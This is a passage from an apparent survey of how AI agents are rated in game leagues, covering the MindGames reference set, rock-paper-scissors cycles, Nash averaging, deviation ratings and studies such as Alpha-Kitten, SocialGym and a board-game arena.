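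An earlier version of the agent in the same ranking, without the choice of tone, had a rating of 1.7 and won 62.4% of its games. Both versions played in one division, so the 12-point gap between them is better evidence for the design than first place is, although they may have met different opponents. Arya and colleagues also tried both versions on 13 written Mafia situations with three language models. The newer version scored higher with one model and slightly lower with the other two. These situations tested deduction, not persuasion, so they can't show whether tone helps.

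### Turning the best entrants into a fixed test

After the contest, the organisers built a test called the MindGames Reference Set (MG-Ref) from the strongest agents. They looked for Efficient agents with high ratings and few errors. In2AI, STARS and RLGaming supply the partners for Blotto, the dilemma and Codenames. RLGaming supplies another agent for Mafia, alongside Tungsten, Odyssean and Phoebus. These agents, which were peer partners during the contest, now serve as frozen partners, much as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed in 2011.

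A new agent plays 198 games on a fixed schedule:

| Game | Schedule | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 3 opponents × 2 seats × 5 repeats | 30 |
| Three-player dilemma | 3 pairs of partners × 3 seats × 2 orders × 2 repeats | 36 |
| Codenames | 4 roles × 3 teammates × 3 repeats | 36 |
| Secret Mafia | 4 choices of which partner appears twice × 6 seats × 4 repeats | 96 |

Fixed random seeds keep the seating, roles and order of matches the same in every run, though the agents' replies can still vary if their language models sample words at random. The new agent's rating changes as it plays, while the reference agents keep their final-stage ratings. The results also give separate error counts for the new agent and its partners in each game.

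*LLM CHESS* (2025) similarly has language models play chess engines with fixed ratings. A model's rating is the one at which its expected total score equals its actual score.

MG-Ref removes several of the contest's problems. As in Melting Pot, every new agent gets the same partners, so developers can't gain by choosing weak opponents. In Blotto and the dilemma, the three reference agents made no recorded errors in 1,061 final-stage appearances, although no agent could make a recorded error in the dilemma.

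The improvement in Codenames is doubtful. STARS gave illegal clues in about a quarter of its games, and the other two reference agents in 6% and 9% of theirs. At these rates, their illegal clues would end more than a third of the new agent's games, which is close to the share of final-stage games with an error. In Mafia, the four reference agents dropped out through their own errors in 0% to 9% of their games. With five seats filled by these agents, such errors would affect nearly one game in five, which is well below the contest's rate but still substantial.

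The schedule is also short, so its win rates are imprecise. With 30 Blotto games, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about ±18 percentage points. In Codenames, the new agent plays each role only nine times, so the margin for each role is about ±33 points. A developer can add repeats, but halving the margin takes four times as many games.

### What the reference set loses with age

All the reference agents date from 2025 and come from the division for small models. This is practical because anyone can store an open model, whereas an agent that relies on a company's model stops working when the company withdraws it. But newer agents may soon beat them in nearly every game, and two agents that both win all 36 dilemma games get the same result even if one is much better. In2AI's agent already won 97.9% of its dilemma games in the contest itself.

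Language models have also become much better at this kind of game, so MG-Ref's partners are becoming outdated, as Melting Pot's bots are. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had current models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Mafia in which each player has a role with its own power. The models bluffed and carried out secret schemes together, though Patel saw limits in their long-term strategy.

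Like Melting Pot's public scenarios, MG-Ref gives developers a fixed target to train for. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three social games. Its win rate in those games against a fixed, much larger model rose from 33% to 81%. In three games it hadn't trained on, its win rate rose only from 39% to 54%. A high score on MG-Ref could similarly come partly from practice with its four games.

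Choosing strong, reliable agents also makes the partners somewhat less varied. When the organisers compared the wording of agents' replies in Blotto, the top three were very similar, while lower-ranked agents differed from them. The test now uses only those top three as Blotto partners. Their similarity may be partly due to format, but a new agent could succeed by learning to beat one style of play. Testing with these partners also doesn't show how well an agent copes with a partner that keeps failing, which some agents will have to do in practice.

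The organisers warn that MG-Ref will increasingly differ from any future live leaderboard, and their software includes instructions for adding new reference agents. Other leagues keep some agents as reference points. IAB Workshop's *The GLEE Competition* (2026) lists the organisers' own models on its leaderboard without ranking them. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, tie their rating scale to the average of unchanged baseline models, so new entrants don't shift it. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), the 20 best card-playing agents also play against a random program and a rule-based one, neither of which ever changes. MG-Ref's organisers could likewise keep the 2025 agents when they add stronger ones.

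## Whether rank in a pool holds against outsiders

An agent's rank in a league can change even when every agent plays as before. Suppose three agents play rock-paper-scissors, and one always plays rock, one paper and one scissors. A win earns 1 point and a draw earns half a point. Each agent beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three earn half the available points. If more agents that always play scissors then join, the rock agent rises to first place and the paper agent falls to last.

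| Agent | Share of points with one scissors agent | With two | With nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 67% | 90% |
| Paper | 50% | 33% | 10% |
| Each scissors agent | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In a pool of one rock agent, one paper agent and two scissors agents, rock scores twice as many points as paper, although paper always beats rock. Elo ratings have the same problem. After a full round robin, they put rock about 183 points above paper, which predicts that rock will take 74% of the points when the two play each other.

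The three moves form a *cycle*, in which rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so no ranking can be correct for every pair. The second scissors agent is a *duplicate*, which adds no new behaviour to the pool but doubles the weight of scissors. If the pool had no cycles and Elo's formula fitted every pair, duplicates would not change the ratings.

In MindGames, one team had submitted seven of the top ten Blotto agents. Pools can also contain cycles, even among strong programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and a rival, Zen. The first version beat the second in 70% of their games, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings fitted to eight Go programs gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings. An extended rating, which adds a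 pair of numbers describing how each program fits into such cycles, gave the right one in all three.

### Nash averaging

The main proposal of Balduzzi and colleagues was a way of weighting opponents that ignores duplicates. It starts by turning each win probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that 50% becomes 0 and 99% becomes about 4.6. Next, imagine two managers who each choose an agent, or a random mix of agents, to play for them. Each manager wants the best odds of beating the other. In this managers' game there is always at least one mix that no other choice beats on average, known as a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, the method takes the most evenly spread one. An agent's *Nash average* is its average log-odds against that mix:

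N(i) = Σ w(j) · A(i, j)

A(i, j) is the log-odds that agent i beats agent j, and w(j) is agent j's share of the mix.

To apply this to rock-paper-scissors, suppose the winning move wins 99% of the time, since the log-odds of a certain win are infinite. With three agents, the mix is a third of each. With a second scissors agent, rock and paper keep their thirds and the two scissors agents get a sixth each. Rock's Nash average is then

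⅓ · (−4.6) + ⅙ · 4.6 + ⅙ · 4.6 = 0

The other three agents also get 0. A plain average of the log-odds over all four agents would give rock +1.15 and paper −1.15. Even two hundred scissors agents wouldn't change the Nash averages, so an organiser could admit every agent without a popular design distorting the results. Weak agents that entrants beat repeatedly, like the baselines on the MindGames ladder, would have no influence.

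The drawback of this protection is that when one agent beats all the others, the mix consists of that agent alone, and everybody's score depends only on how they do against it. That makes sense for choosing a chess champion but poorly suits a social test, where the organiser may care most about how agents deal with ordinary partners. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which they call "a harsh master", takes control away from the user.

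Nash averages can also change abruptly. Suppose agent X beats Y in 82% of games, Y beats Z in 82%, and X and Z are almost level. If Z wins slightly more than half its games against X, the three form a cycle and all get a Nash average of 0. If X wins slightly more than half, it beats both other agents and gets all the weight, and Y's score falls to −1.5. A few games between X and Z can decide whether Y ties for first place or finishes last, although Y played in none of them.

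Nash averaging also can't correct for agents that never entered. In a pool of paper and scissors players, scissors beats paper and gets all the weight. The organiser can't tell from the results that a rock player would beat the leader.

Nash averaging can also be used to choose partners for a fixed test. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) applied it to ten trained teams. Only three got any weight, and they played in different ways, so the researchers used them as the fixed opponents for later evaluations. MindGames chose its reference agents by rating and error count, and ended up with three similar Blotto players. Nash averaging might have produced a more varied set.

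### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging assumes two players and that one's gain is the other's loss. Most social tests don't meet both assumptions. Both players can do well in the prisoner's dilemma, and Mafia has six players. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a rating that duplicates don't affect, for games with any number of players and any payoffs.

Their method imagines a mediator who draws a line-up of agents at random from a known distribution and tells each player which agent to use. A player can follow this advice or ignore it and always use the same agent, a. The *deviation rating* of a is the average gain from ignoring the advice:

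r(a) = Σ σ(s) · [G(a, s) − G(s)]

The sum runs over all line-ups s, where σ(s) is the probability that the mediator draws s. The player earns G(s) by following the advice and G(a, s) by using agent a while everyone else follows the advice. If no player can gain by ignoring the mediator, the distribution is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, and no rating is above zero. Most games have many such equilibria. The method picks one that makes the highest rating as low as possible, fixes the ratings that can't go any lower, and repeats the step for the remaining agents.

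In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, all the agents get a deviation rating of 0, with or without the second scissors agent. Marris and colleagues also tried a version in which both players lose eight points if they choose the same move, and some wins are worth more than others. Plain averages ranked rock first, but favoured scissors when the researchers filled the pool with players that mostly chose paper. The deviation ratings were equal in both pools.

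The method can also rate the three policies in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where always-defect and tit-for-tat tie at about −3.3 and always-cooperate gets −6.0. The mediator draws two tit-for-tat players about 40% of the time and pairs always-defect with always-cooperate the rest of the time. Adding copies of any policy doesn't change the ratings, whereas doubling the number of tit-for-tat partners reversed the order of the top two when they were ranked by plain averages. But the ratings don't show that two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each while two always-defect players earn 10, which most organisers would want to know.

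Ties at the top are common with this kind of rating. In August 2024 results on 18 language-model tasks, Marris and colleagues found four models tied for first, each with its own strengths. This describes the data fairly but is little help to someone who has to choose one model.

The guarantee covers exact copies and agents that pick at random among existing ones. Two versions of the same submission usually behave slightly differently, and their results also differ by chance, so a league can't fully rely on the guarantee.

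Marris and colleagues ran a small experiment that bears on whether a better rating helps find agents that hold up against outsiders. They started with eight random policies for each player, rated them against one another, replaced the worst quarter with new random policies and repeated the process. The games were small enough for a computer to search completely, so they could measure how much a player could gain by switching to the best possible policy, even one outside the pool. Selecting by plain averages and selecting by deviation ratings both reduced this gain in a game of pure competition, but deviation ratings alone reduced it in a game where the players' interests only partly conflicted. The results are encouraging, but they cover only two games, and nobody could make the same measurement for a negotiation in plain language, because it has too many possible policies to search.

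*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) estimates a separate table of results and works out an equilibrium for each context, so the ranking can change with the task.

### Fifty card players and two language models

*Alpha-Kitten*, by Karthik Ragunath Ananda Kumar, compares rank inside a pool with results against outsiders for agents trained to play a two-player version of Exploding Kittens. A player who draws the exploding kitten card loses unless they hold a card that defuses it, so luck plays a large part.

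There were ten training runs, two for each of five recipes. The recipes differed in which earlier agents the new ones learned to copy and which opponents they then practised against. Ananda Kumar saved versions of each agent during training and entered the ten best from each recipe in a 50-agent round robin, with 500 games per pair. The top 20 then met in a playoff, with 2,000 games per pair. Finally, each of the 20 played 200 games against each of two open language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, which received the same game information as text.

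Cycles were common in the 50-agent round robin. Among its top 20 agents, 15% of the possible trios beat one another in a circle. If every match were a coin toss, the figure would be 25%. Some cycles are probably due to luck, because 500 games leave a margin of error of about four percentage points and many pairs were closer than that. But in 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent won by more than the margin of error. Luck alone should produce fewer than five such cases.

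The ranking also depended on how wins were counted. One agent won the largest share of its games, 58.5%, but came only eighth by number of opponents beaten. It won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent and 37% against its hardest. The eventual champion's win rate varied much less, from 49% to 70%.

Rank in the playoff barely predicted success against the language models. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 when players in the playoff were ranked by the number of opponents they beat, and −0.28 when they were ranked by a rating based on all games. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

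| Training recipe | Agents in the playoff | Average playoff place | Wins against the language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied versions of one algorithm (GRPO) | 9 | 5.4 | 88.4% |
| Copied nobody | 2 | 10.0 | 87.6% |
| Copied varied agents | 5 | 14.0 | 85.2% |
| Copied varied agents, practised more with fixed opponents | 3 | 17.7 | 92.7% |
| Copied versions of another algorithm (PPO) | 1 | 18.0 | 87.0% |

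The three agents that trained more against fixed opponents finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff, yet took the top three places against the language models. For these three, the software drew from a set of fixed opponents at least 40% of the time during training. Under the other recipes for which Ananda Kumar kept records, the agents had mostly played earlier versions of themselves by the end of training. The proposed explanation is that playing against itself teaches an agent to beat opponents that play as it does, and the playoff was full of those. This fits the results, but Ananda Kumar didn't test it by varying the 40% minimum.

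Those three agents also account for the negative correlation. Among the other 17, the correlation calculated from the published results is about +0.33, so league rank may carry some information among agents with similar training. Both figures are very uncertain. Even if the 20 agents were unrelated, a measured correlation of −0.12 would be compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to +0.3.

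Nine of the 20 agents, including the champion, were the same agent at different stages of a single training run. An agent's playoff place therefore depended heavily on how it did against those nine, much as rock's score depended on the number of scissors players.

The win rates against the language models were also close, running from 82.5% to 92.8%. Each had a margin of error of about four points, so the order among neighbours is mostly noise, which pulls the correlation towards zero. The way the 20 agents qualified does the same. The league had already removed 30 others for doing badly against their peers, including seven of the ten from the recipe that did best against outsiders, so nobody knows how the removed agents would have done against the language models.

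The outsiders were also weak. Qwen3-30B won only 10.5% of its games against the trained agents and half against a player that moved at random. The comparison shows which agents beat poor players most thoroughly, but a strong human or a better program might have produced a different order. With one game and so many related agents, the correlation is weak evidence. The top three places went to agents from the bottom of the playoff, which is better evidence because agents from the same recipe did best against both language models, the random player and a rule-based program. However, those agents had practised with the random player and the rule-based program, so only the language models were new to them.

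### Ten language models in 22 games

The ten language models in *SocialGym* differ far more in ability, ranging from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini down to Qwen3-1.7B, though all are small or old by the standards of late 2026. They played 22 games in five families: repeated matrix games like the prisoner's dilemma, bargaining, bluffing games, games with secret roles, and games of shifting alliances. The rules decide every result, so no language model has to judge who did well.

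The designers chose a balanced round robin because a model's score depends on whom it plays. They cite Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) for the point that the models behind the other agents affect how a simulated interaction develops. In two-player games, each pair of models meets equally often. In games between two teams, one model fills every seat on a team, and each pair plays equally often with the sides reversed. In free-for-all games, every seat goes to a different model. No model plays itself. The tournament took 4,588 episodes.

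In the games with secret roles, each model gets one rating for the majority side, which has to find its hidden opponents, and another for the minority side, which has to avoid being found. In Resistance, players choose teams for missions while spies try to sabotage them. GPT-5-mini had the highest majority-side rating, 1296, but only a middling rating as a spy, 1076. Qwen2.5-3B had a similar spy rating, 1050, but by far the lowest majority-side rating, 603. A single rating for the game would have hidden these differences between the two sides.

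GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o led the overall ranking, and Qwen3-1.7B came last. But Qwen3-1.7B came first in three games, including Sheriff of Nottingham, in which merchants smuggle goods past an inspector and may offer bribes. Merchants who offered a bribe were carrying contraband 85% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe, while GPT-5-mini inspected only 20%. Taking a bribe earned the inspector slightly more gold than inspecting did, but the smuggler then gained about five gold more than the inspector, and the richest player wins. Qwen3-1.7B's frequent inspections worked because bribes in this pool usually meant contraband. They would probably have worked less well against merchants who also offered bribes when carrying honest goods.

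In the bargaining game, the result depends on the scoring as well as the partners. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half of the tokens, while GPT-4o rejected 78% of such offers. Accepting one leaves a player with more tokens than refusing, but the other player gains even more. Since the ratings depend only on who finished ahead, refusing is better for a player's rating. An organiser who cares about how much agents achieve would prefer to compare the tokens.

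The overall ratings had correlations of roughly 0.75 to 0.9 with outside benchmarks of general knowledge and of reasoning about other people's beliefs. For the economic games alone, the correlations were about −0.1 to 0.4. The high figures are less impressive than they look, because almost any sensible test would rank GPT-5-mini above a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Still, the contrast with *Alpha-Kitten* suggests that a rank is more likely to hold against new opponents when it separates agents of very different ability than when it separates versions of the same agent.

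Although the schedule is balanced, four of the ten models are versions of Qwen and three are versions of Google's Gemma 3, so each model meets these two families in most of its games. The designers warn that the ratings are relative and that they haven't compared the models with human players.

### Fixed reference players in board games

Organisers can gauge a league's overall strength by adding players whose behaviour is known. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten strategy board games, including Splendor and Carcassonne. Its 12 entrants combined nine language models with different *harnesses*, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its memory. They played 480 three-player matches, and each entrant's score was the share of opponents it finished ahead of.

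Three simple programs then played 60 matches each against pairs of these entrants. One chose legal moves at random. Another, a heuristic program, chose moves with fixed rules for each game. The third, a search program, used the same rules to simulate up to 1,024 continuations before each move.

| Player | Average score over ten games |
|---|---|
| Best language-model entrant | 75.6% |
| Search program | 44.6% |
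| Weakest language-model entrant | 16.0% |
| Heuristic program | 10.0% |
| Random program | 0.8% |

Zhang and colleagues kept these matches out of the ratings, so the three programs serve only as points of comparison. A later league could make them anchors by including them in its rating calculations. The random program would be a poor choice. An entrant that beats it 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time are about 400 rating points apart, but both would probably win nearly all of 60 matches. Organisers learn most from matches whose outcome is uncertain, so the search program would be the best anchor of the three.

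Even so, one anchor may not suit every game. The search program scored 83.3% in Brass: Birmingham and 0% in Wingspan, although it played only six matches of each. The order of the anchors can change too. The heuristic program did better than the random one in the board games, but in *Alpha-Kitten* all 20 playoff agents beat the rule-based program more often than they beat the random player. An anchor with fixed behaviour can also vary in strength. *SocialGym*, which also uses a random reference player, notes that the player's results depend on how it picks among legal moves and on who else is at the table.

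If an anchor is built on a language model, the organiser also has to keep its harness unchanged. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.8-Max play Splendor with two different harnesses, from the same starting positions and against the same opponents. It scored 33.3% with one harness and 91.7% with the other. The true gap may be smaller, because the matches used only six starting positions and this was the largest gap in four such comparisons.

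When Zhang and colleagues ranked the entrants in this arena on nine games, the ranking put 83.9% of pairs in the right order for the tenth. That is good evidence that rank carries over to a similar game with the same rivals, but it doesn't show whether rank would hold against new rivals.

### The cost of more opponents

Adding more kinds of opponent to a league means playing many more games. Doubling the pool in a round robin roughly quadruples the number of matches, and each pairing needs more games when results are close. It takes about 2,400 games to tell an agent that wins 52% of its games from one that wins 50%.

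Ananda Kumar could do this because the agents were small networks playing a short game, and still reduced the number of games by playing in stages. A 50-agent round robin with 2,000 games for each pair would have taken 2.45 million games. Playing 500 games for each pair, then 2,000 for each pair among the top 20, took 992,500.

Language models cost much more to run. At the listed prices, Zhang and colleagues spent an average of about $12.65 per entrant on each board game match, but as much as $113 for one model in the long game Ark Nova. The 480 matches come to about $18,200, or $38 each. Twelve entrants can form 220 groups of three, but the budget covered only 48 matches per game, so each pair of entrants met only about twice in each game. Playing every group once in all ten games would have cost about $83,000, or about $770,000 with 24 entrants.

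Having each newcomer play a fixed panel, as MindGames does with its reference set, takes far fewer games, because the number of games grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. But the panel's weaknesses affect every score, and an organiser cannot easily tell whether adding another kind of opponent would change the ranking.

A league can also lose agents when a company withdraws a model. The model's old results remain, but newcomers can't play it. If the rock player left the four-agent league and the organiser recalculated the ratings without its results, the scissors agents would come first. Keeping rock's old results would protect the existing agents' ratings, but a new scissors player would never face the opponent that beats it. Seven of the ten models in *SocialGym* are open, but the top two, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, run only as long as OpenAI offers them, so a later league is most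 likely to lose the strongest opponents.

### Measuring agents better than any human

One argument for leagues is that every other test will eventually be too easy. Balduzzi and colleagues wrote in 2018 that agents trained far beyond human performance "can only really be evaluated against each other". If two Go programs beat every human in every game, matches against humans can't show which program is stronger.

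The same paper shows that it can be hard to say when agents have passed human ability. Several programs had beaten the human score on average across a suite of 54 Atari video games, but the human tied for first under Nash averaging, which gave the most weight to the games that agents found hardest. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the suite contained too many games that suited the programs. Those 2018 programs are long out of date, but a claim to have passed human ability still depends on how much each task counts.

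*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues for measuring separate capabilities on standard scales based on how people perform. One example is the number of hours a software engineer needs for a task. Such a scale can extend beyond what one person can do, since it can include a project that would take an engineer ten years. Social ability is harder to measure this way because the difficulty of a negotiation depends on the other party. Human results would provide a norm for dealing with people, or with programs that people have also played against, but they wouldn't show how hard it is to deal with an agent that no human can handle.

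The argument for purely relative measurement is strongest in purely competitive games, where one side's points come from the other's. Even there, if a game is small enough to search completely, a tester can evaluate an agent independently of the other entrants by measuring how much the best possible opponent would gain against it, as Marris and colleagues did for their pools.

Cooperative games have a fixed scoring scale. A Hanabi team can score at most 25 points, and a tester can compare the value of a negotiated deal with the best deal available. These scales stay the same however skilled the players are, so the tester doesn't need a relative rating based on wins. But a Hanabi score still depends on the other people or programs in the team, so the tester still has to choose partners.
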